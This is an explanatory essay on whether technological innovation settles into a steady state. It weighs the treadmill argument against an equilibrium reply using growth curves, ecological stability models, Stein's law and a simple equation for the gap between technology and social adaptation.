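# Does technological development settle into a steady state?

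## What the steady-state claim says

The steady-state view holds that innovation cannot outpace society indefinitely, because social systems, like natural ones, tend to settle. Its defenders usually offer it in reply to the worry that society is on an innovation treadmill, where each innovation creates problems that only another innovation can solve, and the next one has to arrive sooner than the last. Antibiotics are a small example. When doctors prescribe one widely, bacteria become resistant to it, and doctors then need a new drug.

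Much of the dispute is about adaptation, meaning the changes in skills, habits, firms, laws and institutions that let a society use a technology and handle its effects. Adaptation takes time, so there is always some gap, called the adaptation gap, between the technology a society has and the technology it has adapted to. Hardly anyone denies that this gap exists, but people disagree about whether it keeps growing.

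### The treadmill argument

Written out in steps, the worry runs like this:

1. Important innovations create new problems along with their benefits.
2. People can solve some of those problems only by innovating again.
3. Each round of innovation works faster or reaches further than the one before, so its problems become urgent sooner.
4. The needed innovations must therefore come at ever shorter intervals.
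5. People and institutions can adapt only at a limited speed.
6. So the adaptation gap grows, until society either misses an innovation it needed or loses control of the ones it has.

Antibiotics illustrate the first two steps but not necessarily the third, since a new drug might stay useful longer than the old one did. The third step distinguishes a treadmill from ordinary problem-solving, and it needs separate evidence.

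The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, defends the later part of the argument. He points out that economic models usually treat innovation purely as a source of efficiency, although it also brings technologies that people can use for mass destruction and chemicals with unknown health effects. Institutions would have to find remedies as fast as such problems emerge, which gets harder if innovation speeds up. Pueyo draws on *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, which described how the Green Revolution in farming had improved life in some regions and done clear social harm in others. Meadows and colleagues attributed the difference to the institutions each region already had. This is decent evidence that adaptation is slow and that it matters, but it doesn't show that institutions fall further behind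 with each new technology.

Pueyo also explains acceleration without step 3. On his account, production grows exponentially and the number of innovations rises with cumulative production, so more innovations appear each year. This does not require a chain of problems and solutions, so the adaptation gap could widen even if there were no treadmill in the strict sense.

An article in Big Think offers a rule of thumb for the speed limit in step 5. A system can usually adjust to changes that take at least about as long as its natural timescale, but strong changes that come much faster may break it. The article's admittedly naive estimate of that timescale for human society is a lifetime, roughly a century. A great deal changed between 1820 and 1920, and society did not fall apart.

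### The equilibrium reply

*The Treadmill of Progress* (2015), a short blog post written in response to a lecture and a course text, makes the case for equilibrium directly, though without data. The post leaves several steps implicit. What follows is a reconstruction that supplies them:

1. Natural and social systems tend to correct imbalances and settle into a steady state.
2. Innovation that keeps outrunning people's capacity to follow it is an imbalance.
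3. People who cannot keep up with new technology, or who dislike it, buy and support less of it.
4. Weaker demand makes innovation less profitable, so firms do less of it.
5. Innovation therefore falls back toward a pace that people can absorb, and the treadmill does not last.

Steps 3 and 4 describe a negative feedback, a response that pushes a system back toward its earlier state. (A positive feedback pushes it further away.) The argument depends mostly on these two steps, because step 1 is a generalization from other systems and cannot establish that this one has an effective negative feedback.

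The blogger soon finds a problem with the brake. In a survey discussed at the lecture, more than half the participants felt that technology was moving too quickly, yet people kept buying it. The blogger considers whether critics keep quiet for fear of seeming to oppose progress, but rejects this because strong opposition on such a scale could not stay hidden. The blogger argues instead that purchases reveal what people really want, and that their complaints reflect the effort of learning new things.

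This preserves the idea that customers control the pace of innovation, but it undermines step 3. If people keep buying technology that they say is moving too fast, their discomfort is not reducing demand, so step 3 fails in the situation it was meant for. Pueyo suggests this might happen because market competition forces workers to keep adapting whether they like it or not, and because many firms direct their innovation at capturing attention and shaping preferences, so firms partly create demand. Demand may also persist when a technology's harms fall on people other than its buyers. The blogger mentions that engineers developed nuclear reactors faster than they developed ways to dispose of the waste. A household buying electricity from such a reactor had little reason to buy less of it, because the waste was a problem for other people and later years.

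The blogger's description of the treadmill as "unstable" raises another difficulty, because an unstable process has to end but can end badly. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) start from the treadmill that the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived from the growth of cities, and they agree that no civilization can stay on it. They think a civilization can leave it only by collapsing or by deliberately putting long-term stability ahead of growth. Only the second outcome resembles the settling down predicted in the equilibrium reply.

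Even if the reply is sound, it only ties the pace of innovation to the pace at which people can absorb new technology. It sets no limit on either, and if people get better at absorbing new technology, innovation can speed up too. So the reply does not show that technological development levels off.

### Four meanings of "steady state"

Writers on this subject use the phrase for at least four different conditions.

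- Standstill: no further important technologies appear. A cook who owns every kitchen appliance she will ever want, and buys only replacements, has reached a standstill.
- Steady pace: a constant number of innovations arrives each year, so percentage growth falls. A library that buys 1,000 books a year grows by 10 percent when it holds 10,000 books and by 1 percent when it holds 100,000.
- Steady growth: technology improves by a constant percentage each year. Savings at a fixed rate of compound interest behave this way, and economists call the equivalent in a whole economy a balanced growth path.
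- Bounded gap: the adaptation gap stays finite, whatever the pace of innovation. Think of a driver who stays fifty meters behind the car in front while both cars speed up.

The first three describe technology alone, while the fourth describes a relation between technology and society, so evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. If ten important innovations arrive every year and a society can absorb eight, the rate of innovation is steady, but the backlog grows by two a year and reaches a hundred after fifty years. The example of the two cars shows the reverse, acceleration without a growing gap.

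Some writers think the two cars are close to the truth. In *The Case against Future Shock*, Kleiner and Gordon accept that change is getting faster, as Alvin Toffler predicted when he coined the term "future shock", but suggest that its impact on human culture has arguably held steady since at least the Industrial Revolution. In The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, Jason Crawford goes further and argues that societies have become better at adapting even relative to the pace of change, because science detects problems earlier and modern communications, transport and industry allow a quicker response. In one example, he compares two industrial poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. Matches made with white phosphorus date from 1830, and governments did not widely ban it until 1912. Radium paint came into use around 1914 and was gone, by Crawford's estimate,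 by 1960 or 1970, so it lasted at most 56 years, compared with more than 80 for white phosphorus. Crawford says that he thought of his examples off the top of his head and may have favored ones that supported his argument. Even a reliable trend toward faster responses would not tell us the size of the gap, since the number of hazards that need a response might be rising at the same time.

People use "steady state" loosely, which causes confusion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind forecasts about artificial intelligence, describes three possible worlds. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than the innovations they hold up, runs away into a "singularity" if innovations grow faster, and reaches a steady state if the two keep pace. This steady state includes development that is roughly linear and development that alternates between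 speeding up and slowing down. The study contrasts it with exponential growth, but growth economists use "steady state" to mean exponential growth at a constant rate.

### Four shapes of growth

The arguments also rely on different models of how technology grows. Under linear growth, the level of technology rises by the same amount every year, while under exponential growth it rises by the same percentage. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself increases as the level rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the level approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

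Every row in the table starts at 100 and initially grows at 2 percent a year. The level could stand for any measure of technology, such as output per hour of work. The numbers are invented for illustration, and t is the number of years elapsed.

| Shape | Level after t years | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 2t | 100 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 198 | 300 |
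| Exponential | 100 × e^(0.02t) | 100 | 122 | 149 | 223 | 266 | 739 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 ÷ (1 − 0.02t) | 100 | 125 | 167 | 500 | 5,000 | no value |
| Logistic, ceiling 500 | 500 ÷ (1 + 4e^(−0.025t)) | 100 | 122 | 146 | 202 | 230 | 376 |

The hyperbolic row has no value for year 100 because its formula reaches infinity in year 50, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by then. Each doubling of the hyperbolic level takes half as long as the last, starting at 25 years. The exponential level doubles every 35 years, while the linear level takes 50 years to double and another 100 to double again.

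Technology advances by a steady amount each year under linear growth and by a steady percentage under exponential growth, while under logistic growth it eventually stops advancing, or nearly stops. One reason to expect it to stop is technological maturity, a hypothetical state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. None of these curves shows whether the gap between the technology that exists and the technology to which society has adapted stays bounded. That would require a second curve, for the technology to which society has adapted.

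Whether intervals between innovations shrink depends partly on what counts as one innovation. If each innovation adds 20 points to the level, the first takes about nine years on the exponential row, the second under eight and the third under seven. The interval on the same row stays at 35 years if each innovation instead doubles the level. Only the hyperbolic row gives shrinking intervals on both ways of counting.

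In the table, the exponential and logistic levels are the same to the nearest whole number in year 10 and differ by only about 2 percent in year 20, although the logistic curve will level off at 500 and the exponential will keep growing. With noisy real data, nobody could tell them apart at that stage. As Fisher and Severini recount, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years over whether human progress as a whole is exponential or is passing through the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the leveling off will take. It is also hard to estimate a ceiling before growth reaches it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72 percent; Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92 percent and still rising.

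### From the stationary state to cultural lag

Economists were discussing the end of growth long before anyone drew these curves. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, John Stuart Mill argued that all growth in wealth leads toward a "stationary state" in which capital and population stop increasing. He thought the richest countries would reach it very soon if production methods stopped improving and capital stopped flowing abroad. They had not reached it already, he wrote, because "the goal itself flies before us", meaning that innovation kept postponing it. Mill rather welcomed the prospect. He thought people might go on improving the industrial arts as successfully as ever after growth ended, and use the improvements to shorten their working day. His stationary state is therefore a steady state of capital and population, and it is compatible with any of the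 four shapes of technological growth.

The historian Henry Adams took nearly the opposite view. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", extrapolated from the rate at which coal output doubled, and in 1909 he predicted that the rate of technological progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed without this happening, which counts against his curve and his date but does not rule out milder acceleration.

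While Mill and Adams were concerned with the course of progress itself, the sociologist William F. Ogburn studied the delay between changes in material culture and changes in laws, customs and institutions. In a 1922 book, which Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* lists as his first systematic treatment of the idea, he argued that material culture tends to change first and that the interval before the rest follows, the cultural lag, is a period of social trouble. The psychologist Floyd Allport, reviewing the book in *Social Change* (1924), singled out the example of the family. The move from farming to industry upset the family's economic and social organization, and the trouble lasted until society adopted compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labor laws.

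The lag in that example ends, but a single such case is compatible with either side of the present dispute, which is about whether new lags begin faster than old ones close. The concept of cultural lag does not settle that question. It has also been criticized as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* traces this objection through the reception of Ogburn's work, where the concept stayed popular partly because it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. Somebody has to decide which laws or habits a technology calls for before anyone can say that society is late in producing them, so any measurement of the adaptation gap depends on the quality of that decision.

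### Two questions for the evidence

Whether innovation stops accelerating may depend on whether one measures the amount gained each year or the percentage gained. In exponential growth, the yearly amount rises but the percentage stays constant. In hyperbolic growth both rise, and in linear growth neither does. A long enough record of technological change could in principle distinguish these patterns, though a ceiling is hard to spot in advance.

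To tell whether the adaptation gap stays bounded, one needs both a record of inventions and a record of how people, firms and legislatures adjusted to them. The second record must show how long the adjustments took and how many were still unfinished when the next invention arrived.

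## The analogy with natural and social equilibria

The equilibrium reply starts from the generalization that natural and social systems tend to correct imbalances and settle. Some clearly do, but the generalization supports a conclusion about innovation only if complex systems normally settle, or at least those that resemble technology in the relevant way. Biologists and economists have studied many systems that never settle, and others that settled for a very long time and then changed permanently.

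### Three systems that settle

The human body keeps its temperature close to 37 degrees Celsius in both snow and desert heat. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for this kind of self-regulation. According to *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution*, it requires a sensor that detects a change, an effector that can act on it, and a negative feedback connecting the two. When the body overheats, nerve cells detect the rise in temperature, and the body sweats until it cools. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) describes a mechanical equivalent, the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines. The engine spun a pair of metal balls around a shaft. If it ran too fast, the balls swung outward and reduced the flow of steam, and if it ran too slowly, they dropped and let in more.

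Even this best case supports a standstill less than it seems to. Billman notes that Cannon deliberately built "homeostasis" from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same", because the body keeps its internal conditions within a range and can shift that range when necessary. The body also regulates only some things, so a child's temperature stays level for years while the child doubles in height. The biologist Conrad Waddington preferred the term "homeorhesis", for a system that returns to a path of change after a disturbance. If technology behaved like that, it would grow steadily rather than stand still.

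Animal populations can settle at a steady size without any sensor or target. On an island with enough food for 1,000 deer, a small herd might grow by 20 percent a year. As the herd gets bigger, each deer finds less food, so fewer fawns survive and more adults starve. The logistic equation, the simplest for this process, gives a yearly growth rate of 20 percent × (1 − N/1,000), where N is the number of deer. The herd grows by 18 percent a year when there are 100 deer, by 10 percent when there are 500, and not at all when there are 1,000. With 1,200 deer it shrinks by 4 percent. The equation assumes that hunger affects births and deaths immediately. If the effect takes several years, the herd can grow well past 1,000, strip the island of vegetation and crash.

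Human populations have been harder to fit to this pattern because people can raise their own limits. An article in American Heritage describes two famous warnings. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that food production could not keep up with a population growing geometrically, and Stanley Jevons insisted in 1865 that modern society would soon collapse as Britain exhausted its coal. The world's population has grown from about one billion when Malthus wrote to more than eight billion now. Food supply did limit population at any given time, but innovation kept raising the limit. Anyone who compares technology to the deer therefore needs to identify a limit that technology cannot raise.

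When wheat is scarce in a market, its price rises, so people buy less and farmers plant more until the amount for sale matches the amount people want. This is negative feedback, but in the standard model a new technology is a disturbance from outside. Parker (2016) explains in *Technological Change and Dynamic Equilibrium* that the model compares two snapshots, one before a change and one after. It can show how wheat prices settle after the invention of a better harvester, but not whether people will stop inventing better ones.

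Parker then describes a model by the economist William Baumol in which firms compete mainly by innovating. A manufacturer that discovers a cheaper way to make its product can sell at the old price and keep the difference until its rivals copy the method. The price then falls to match the new cost, and the manufacturer needs another innovation to earn extra profit. It could save money for a while by closing its laboratory, but its rivals would keep cutting their costs and eventually drive it out of the industry. Each firm therefore keeps innovating, and spends on research whatever it earns beyond a normal profit. If firms had any excess left after that spending, new innovators would enter and compete it away.

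Baumol's model is a serious problem for the equilibrium reply, which assumes that falling profits slow innovation. In the model, competition erodes profits, and firms innovate in response. The negative feedback regulates profits but doesn't slow innovation. However, nothing in the model forces firms to innovate faster every year, so it doesn't produce a treadmill with shrinking intervals between innovations either.

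### Many stable parts can make an unstable whole

The organs of a body regulate each other so well partly because they evolved together. In 1972, Robert May, a physicist who turned to ecology, modeled what happens when many self-correcting parts affect one another at random.

May imagined n species, each of which would return to its normal numbers after a small disturbance if the others had no effect on it. He then connected them. Any given species affects any other with probability C, the effect is as likely to be helpful as harmful, and its typical strength is σ. Let d be the rate at which a species recovers by itself, which May set to 1. Allesina and Tang (2012), whose *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* extends his work, give the condition for a large system to be stable in a form equivalent to this:

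σ√(nC) < d

If the left side is larger than d, the system is almost certainly unstable. Each species receives pushes from about nC others. These pushes have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable when each species' own recovery is stronger than this combined push.

If σ = 0.2, C = 0.25 and d = 1, the left side is 0.2 × √9 = 0.6 for 36 species, so the system is stable. For 144 species it is 0.2 × √36 = 1.2, so the system is unstable, although every species in it would be stable alone. The limit is 100 species, and doubling the rate of recovery raises it to 400.

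The obvious objection to May's theory is that large, complicated ecosystems exist, such as tropical forests and coral reefs (Jacquet 2016). Barzel (2020) describes this seeming contradiction as a long-standing challenge. Part of the answer is that real ecosystems are not random. May himself pointed out that grouping species makes a system more likely to be stable. In one set of computer simulations, almost no 12-species systems with 15 percent of the possible links were stable, but 35 percent were stable when the same proportion of links fell within three separate groups of four.

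Stability also depends on the kind of interaction. Allesina and Tang found that predator-prey relationships stabilize a system, while competition and mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, destabilize it. Predators and prey form a negative feedback loop, since more rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat more rabbits. A predator-prey network can be stable at any size if the species are coupled tightly enough.

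Many technologies behave more like mutualists. Electric cars make charging stations more profitable, and charging stations make electric cars more useful. This resemblance is too loose to show that technology is unstable, and May's condition concerns recovery from small disturbances, not the pace of innovation. But the resemblance undermines a common intuition behind the equilibrium reply, that society as a whole must correct its mistakes if firms, households and governments each correct their own.

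### Constant change as a steady state

Baumol called his model a "Red-Queen game", after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen had already used the character to describe evolution in 1973. His data covered the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Zliobaite, 2017) reports that he expected older groups to be more likely to go extinct, but found that age made no difference.

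Suppose 10 percent of the genera in some larger group die out every million years. Of 100 genera, 90 remain after one million years, 81 after two million and 73 after three million. The 73 survivors have had three million years to adapt, but each still has a 10 percent chance of dying out in the next million. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. If foxes get faster, rabbits have to get faster too, and neither becomes less likely to die out. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen's paper was about extinction, and that the usual summary, in which fitness stays constant because the environment keeps changing, subtly misrepresents it.

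The law is now in some doubt. Nautilus (2025) reports that researchers at the University of Zurich modeled data from 20,000 fossils of sharks, rays and their relatives and found that younger species were more likely to die out. The mechanism has better support. For example, biologists used layers of pond sediment to reconstruct the evolution of water fleas and a bacterial parasite, and found that the two kept changing in response to each other, as the hypothesis predicts.

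Van Valen's picture counts against the idea that natural systems come to rest, because its steady state is one of continual change. But it doesn't help the treadmill argument much, since a treadmill has to speed up and Van Valen's extinction rate is constant. Over the longer fossil record the rate may have fallen. *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record* describes a decline since the Cambrian, interrupted by mass extinctions, in how many marine families died out per unit of time. The closest counterpart for technology would be a bounded gap, in which society keeps running and stays about the same distance behind. In 1984 Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith built a model of evolution around a similar quantity, the average distance by which species lag behind their best possible adaptation. They showed that species could keep evolving indefinitely even if the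 physical environment never changed.

### Equilibria that end

The paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972 that a typical species hardly changes for millions of years, and that most evolutionary change happens in comparatively short bursts when new species branch off. They named this pattern punctuated equilibrium. A 1991 model by Stuart Kauffman and Sönke Johnsen suggests one way it could arise. They represented each species as a string of bits and made its success depend partly on the strings of other species. A mutation that improves one species can change what works best for the species it interacts with. Those species then change too, so one small change sometimes sets off many more.

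An observer who saw only a period of little change would probably conclude that evolution had finished. Anyone who infers a steady state from a few decades of slow technological progress risks the same mistake.

Atmospheric oxygen had an even longer quiet period. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) cites evidence that bacteria were already releasing oxygen by photosynthesis 2.9 billion years ago, and that it occasionally built up in the air. But oxygen reacted with methane and other gases, which kept it at or below about one part per million. About 2.45 billion years ago, as the supply of those gases declined, oxygen passed a threshold of a few parts per million and then rose quickly, probably to about 1 percent of the atmosphere.

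*An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* explains why there were two stable levels of oxygen. At very low concentrations, oxygen and methane destroy each other. Once oxygen reaches a pressure of around a thousandth of a bar, an ozone layer begins to form and blocks ultraviolet light that would otherwise break up water vapor lower down. The fragments of water drive the reactions that consume oxygen and methane, so with fewer fragments the oxygen lasts longer. More oxygen therefore helps to preserve oxygen, and *Oxidative metabolisms catalyzed Earth’s oxygenation* notes that a switch between alternative stable states always needs at least one such positive feedback.

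Oxygen's rise may not have been smooth. According to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, oxygen overshot to between 1 and 40 percent of its present level and then apparently collapsed before 2.06 billion years ago. Simulations in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event* (Wogan, Catling and colleagues, 2022) also allow large swings during the initial rise. In the model from *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021), the transition can be sudden and irreversible or gradual and reversible, depending on what produces and removes oxygen.

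Still, oxygen did not permanently return to its old trace levels. For more than 400 million years, somebody monitoring the air would have had excellent evidence that oxygen levels corrected themselves. They would have been wrong to expect this to continue, because the negative feedback worked only within a certain range.

### Why stable things are common

A more general argument for equilibrium, which doesn't depend on any particular feedback, is that unstable arrangements disappear, so most of what we see around us is stable. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, credits a version of this argument to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Ashby argued that any system whose changes are not completely reversible will tend to leave its unstable states.

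The effect can be large. Suppose people set up ten institutions every century, of which nine fail after ten years and one lasts a thousand years. After the first thousand years, a visitor would find on average about one short-lived institution (9 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.9) and ten long-lived ones. More than 90 percent of the institutions the visitor saw would be long-lived, although only 10 percent of those set up were.

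The argument does prove that lasting arrangements are overrepresented among the ones that exist, especially the old ones. It also gives us some reason to trust an institution that has already survived many shocks of the kind it now faces. It gives us much less reason to expect a new arrangement to last. Industrial technology is only a few centuries old, and we cannot compare it with a large number of earlier industrial civilizations. The argument also doesn't imply that unstable arrangements end gently, since the nine short-lived institutions in the example failed rather than settling down.

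Selection can also favor acceleration. Heylighen argues that whichever firm or technique gets more output from the same input wins, its competitors have to follow, and the savings free up time and money for further research. He therefore expects innovation to accelerate, and he extrapolates a hyperbolic growth model to a singularity around 2040. That forecast requires much more than selection, but his use of Ashby's idea is legitimate, since a process can last by continuing to change.

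Our civilization has survived its innovations so far, but this is weaker evidence of a reliable stabilizing mechanism than it first appears, because nobody lives in a civilization that innovation has already wiped out. Watson discusses the same problem for the history of life. Humans could only find themselves on a planet where every step needed for humans had already happened, however unlikely those steps were.

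### Stein's law

Perhaps the treadmill has to stop because it cannot run forever. Popik's *“If something cannot go on forever, it will stop” (Stein’s Law)* quotes the January 1986 testimony to a congressional committee in which the economist Herbert Stein gave this reasoning its best-known form. Stein (1997) later explained that he was talking about the balance-of-payments deficit, and was answering people who thought that if it could not go on forever, somebody had to take steps to stop it.

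The law is true almost by definition, so an argument that relies on it has to show that something cannot go on forever. This is easy for some versions of the treadmill. If the first interval between innovations is 20 years and each interval is half the one before, infinitely many innovations have to arrive within 40 years, which is impossible. It is harder to show for a gap that widens by the same amount every year, because this is arithmetically possible. One would need a separate reason to think that a society cannot live with an ever larger gap.

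Even when Stein's law applies, it leaves open how the process will stop. For example, bacteria multiplying in a flask of sugar solution can level off in number if a pump adds fresh solution and drains the old at a constant rate. If nobody adds anything, they run out of sugar and most eventually die. If the flask also contains a second sugar that they can digest only with different enzymes, they may pause, switch to that sugar and start multiplying again. Stein's law holds in all three cases, since the original growth could not have gone on forever.

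Economies can change regime in a similar way. Capitalism survived the Depression, but Stein remarked that what survived "was not the capitalism of 1929". According to a Levy Economics Institute paper (1993), Franklin Roosevelt's government replaced a failed model of capitalism between 1933 and 1937 with one that lasted almost half a century. If innovation reaches a limit under one set of institutions or energy sources, it might stay there, or it might accelerate again after people change the institutions.

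Stein's law doesn't specify when a trend will stop either. WIST, a collection of quotations, credits Stein with saying that economists are better at recognizing an unsustainable trend than at predicting when it will end. If people had to keep adapting to new technology for another three hundred years, the certainty that it would eventually stop would be little comfort to those living now.

### What the analogy needs

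An analogy with a body or a market is convincing only if we can identify a negative feedback in technology that does the same job. A widening adaptation gap must trigger a response that narrows the gap or slows the innovations that widen it. Negative feedbacks that regulate something else, such as the strong one that regulates profit in Baumol's model, are not enough.

The feedback also has to be strong enough. *Systems Biology* quotes one of Cannon's principles, that a tendency to change meets increased resistance. According to the same source, this can fail because the regulating mechanism stops working or because the disturbance is more than it can handle. The consumer demand invoked in *The Treadmill of Progress* looks weak, since people kept buying technology that they said was moving too fast. Inability to use a technology is a better candidate, since people have little reason to buy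 a machine that nobody can operate. But it restrains only technologies that are too difficult for their users, not those that are easy to use and harm somebody else.

Finally, the feedback has to be quick enough for the pace of innovation. Governments did not widely ban white phosphorus matches until some 80 years after the matches appeared. The tolerable delay depends partly on the strength of the response, because a strong correction that comes late can overshoot. But a response time that was once adequate may become too slow if innovation speeds up. A legislature that takes ten years to regulate a product is one generation behind if a new generation of the product comes out every ten years, but five generations behind if one comes out every two years.

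## When adaptation keeps up: a simple model

Whether a feedback is strong and quick enough to contain the adaptation gap depends on how several speeds compare, which is easier to work out with an equation than in words. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. Its core is close to a model that *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) uses to study the value of education.

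### The basic equation

Suppose one number describes the level of a society's technology and another describes the level to which the society has adapted. Divide the first by the second, take the natural logarithm, and call the result L. If the society has fully adapted, L is 0. If its technology is 22 percent ahead, L is 0.2, and if its technology is 7.4 times the adapted level, L is 2. L changes each year by

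L′ = g + bL − aL

Here g is the basic pace of innovation, the rate at which technology would improve if there were no gap. The speed of adaptation is a, so if a is 10 percent a year, people and institutions close about a tenth of the gap each year, before counting any new technology. The effect of the gap on innovation is b, which is positive if unsolved problems push people to innovate more, as on the treadmill, and negative if people who can't keep up buy less new technology, as in the equilibrium reply.

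The gap stops changing when innovation and adaptation run at the same speed, which happens at

L = g ÷ (a − b)

The gap settles at a steady width only if b is less than a. A wider gap then shrinks toward that width, and a narrower one grows toward it. If b equals a, the gap widens by g every year, and if b is greater than a, it widens faster and faster.

The table shows technology as a multiple of the adapted level when g is 2 percent, a is 10 percent and the society starts with no gap.

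| Effect of the gap on innovation (b) | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 (L = 0.2) |
| 9% | 1.21 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.4 (L = 2.0) |
| 12% | 1.25 | 5.6 | 595 | no limit |

With b at zero, the gap settles even though nothing slows innovation. Adaptation speeds up as the gap widens, and this negative feedback is enough to make the gap settle. The brake on innovation sought in the equilibrium reply is therefore unnecessary in this version of the model.

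With b at 9 percent the gap also settles. Technology ends up improving by 20 percent a year (2% + 9% × 2.0), ten times the basic pace, and society has to adapt at the same rate to stay 7.4 times behind. So even in a steady state, the gap can be large and people can have to keep adapting quickly to stop it from growing. After ten years this society would also be hard to distinguish from the one with b at 12 percent, whose gap never settles.

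This steady state is less delicate than Fisher and Severini's balance between bottlenecks and innovations, since any b below a will do.

Nelson and Phelps have no b in their model, because they assume that the available technology improves at a constant rate whatever happens. Each year, producers close a fixed share of the gap between that technology and the technology in use. With the same 2 and 10 percent, their gap settles at 20 percent (they measure it as a percentage, not a logarithm). They expect the share to rise with education, and note that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They concede that some of this correlation may be spurious, because some farmers were both progressive and educated thanks to prosperous families. This is reasonable evidence that education raises a for producers, but it tells us little about how quickly legislatures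 or customs adjust.

### When innovation speeds up

If g doubles to 4 percent while a stays at 10 percent and b at zero, the gap doubles to 0.4, which puts technology 49 percent above the adapted level. If g reaches 8 percent, the gap is 0.8 and technology is more than twice the adapted level. If g keeps rising without limit, the gap stays bounded only if a − b rises at least in proportion. With g at 8 percent and b still at zero, holding the gap at 0.2 would take an adaptation speed of 40 percent.

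The lag in any steady state of this model is 1/a years, whatever the pace of innovation, so measuring the gap in years can hide its growth. When g is 2 percent and the gap is 0.2, the society has adapted to the technology of ten years ago, because ten years of growth at 2 percent add up to 0.2. When g is 8 percent and the gap is 0.8, the lag is still ten years. A historian who found that societies had always taken about ten years to adjust might conclude that nothing had changed, although people now had four times as much to catch up on. To keep the gap at 0.2 when g is 8 percent, the lag would have to fall to two and a half years.

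Jason Crawford's comparison of white phosphorus with radium is about lags of this kind. When innovation accelerates, the gap stays bounded only if the lags shorten as fast as the pace rises.

Faster innovation might itself make people adapt faster. In both of Nelson and Phelps's models, the return to education is higher when technology advances more quickly, which gives people and governments a reason to invest in it. More education would then raise a when g rises. But Nelson and Phelps don't model how much education people get, and an incentive to adapt faster doesn't guarantee that adaptation speeds up in proportion. To tell whether it has, we need evidence about how quickly people, firms and institutions take up technology.

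### A ceiling on adaptation

In the basic equation, a society adapts twice as fast when the gap is twice as wide, however wide the gap is. The treadmill argument instead relies on there being a maximum amount that a society can adapt in a year, which we call m.

In a society with g at 5 percent, a at 10 percent and m at 2 percent, adaptation reaches its ceiling when the gap is 0.2, because 10 percent of 0.2 is 2 percent. If b is zero, the gap then widens by 0.03 every year indefinitely. After a century, technology is about 21 times the adapted level. A positive b makes this worse.

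When g exceeds m, only a negative b can stop the gap from growing. As long as the society is at its ceiling, the gap settles at

L = (g − m) ÷ |b|

With b at −10 percent, that is 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.3, or technology 35 percent ahead. Innovation has slowed from 5 percent to 2 percent a year (5% − 10% × 0.3), exactly the pace at which the society can adapt. (A brake stronger than 15 percent would settle the gap before the society reached its ceiling. With b at −20 percent, the gap is about 0.17 and innovation runs at about 1.7 percent a year.)

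This is the equilibrium reply's best case, but the reply now depends entirely on the brake. If people's discomfort doesn't reduce what they buy, b may be close to zero. A weak brake also helps much less than the final pace of innovation suggests. With b at −1 percent, innovation still ends up at 2 percent a year, but the gap is 3.0, which means technology is 20 times the adapted level.

A ceiling on adaptation can also make a steady state fragile. Let g be 2 percent, a 10 percent, b 5 percent and m 5 percent. The gap settles at 0.4 and returns there after small disturbances. At a gap of 0.6, however, innovation runs at 5 percent a year (2% + 5% × 0.6), which is as fast as this society can adapt. If a burst of invention, or a war that cripples its institutions, pushes the gap beyond 0.6, innovation permanently outruns adaptation. Oxygen in the early atmosphere had a similar threshold. If the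 gap always returned to 0.4 over a century, that would be good evidence that small disturbances are safe, but almost no evidence about large ones.

### A delay in the response

People need time to notice a problem, agree about it and act, so today's adaptation may be a response to the gap of some years ago. With b at zero and no ceiling, the equation becomes

L′(t) = g − a × L(t − τ)

where τ is the delay in years. The steady level is still g/a, but the gap may never settle there. It does so only if a × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. For a speed of 10 percent a year, the longest tolerable delay is 15.7 years.

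The π/2 comes from a delay of a quarter of a cycle. When the gap swings above and below its steady level, an immediate response pushes hardest when the gap is farthest from that level, and the swings die out. A response that arrives a quarter of a cycle late pushes hardest as the gap passes its steady level on the way down, so the gap falls as far below that level as it had risen above it. The swings then repeat forever, each lasting about 63 years in this example. A longer delay makes them grow.

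Even a tolerable delay can cause problems. In *Differential equation with a small delay*, Cook describes a theorem under which a delay below a certain bound leaves the basic behavior of such an equation unchanged. Here the bound is a × τ < 1/e, or a delay of less than about 3.7 years. If the delay is between 3.7 and 15.7 years, the gap overshoots before it settles. It can even fall below zero, which would mean that a society had trained workers and written rules for technology that did not yet exist.

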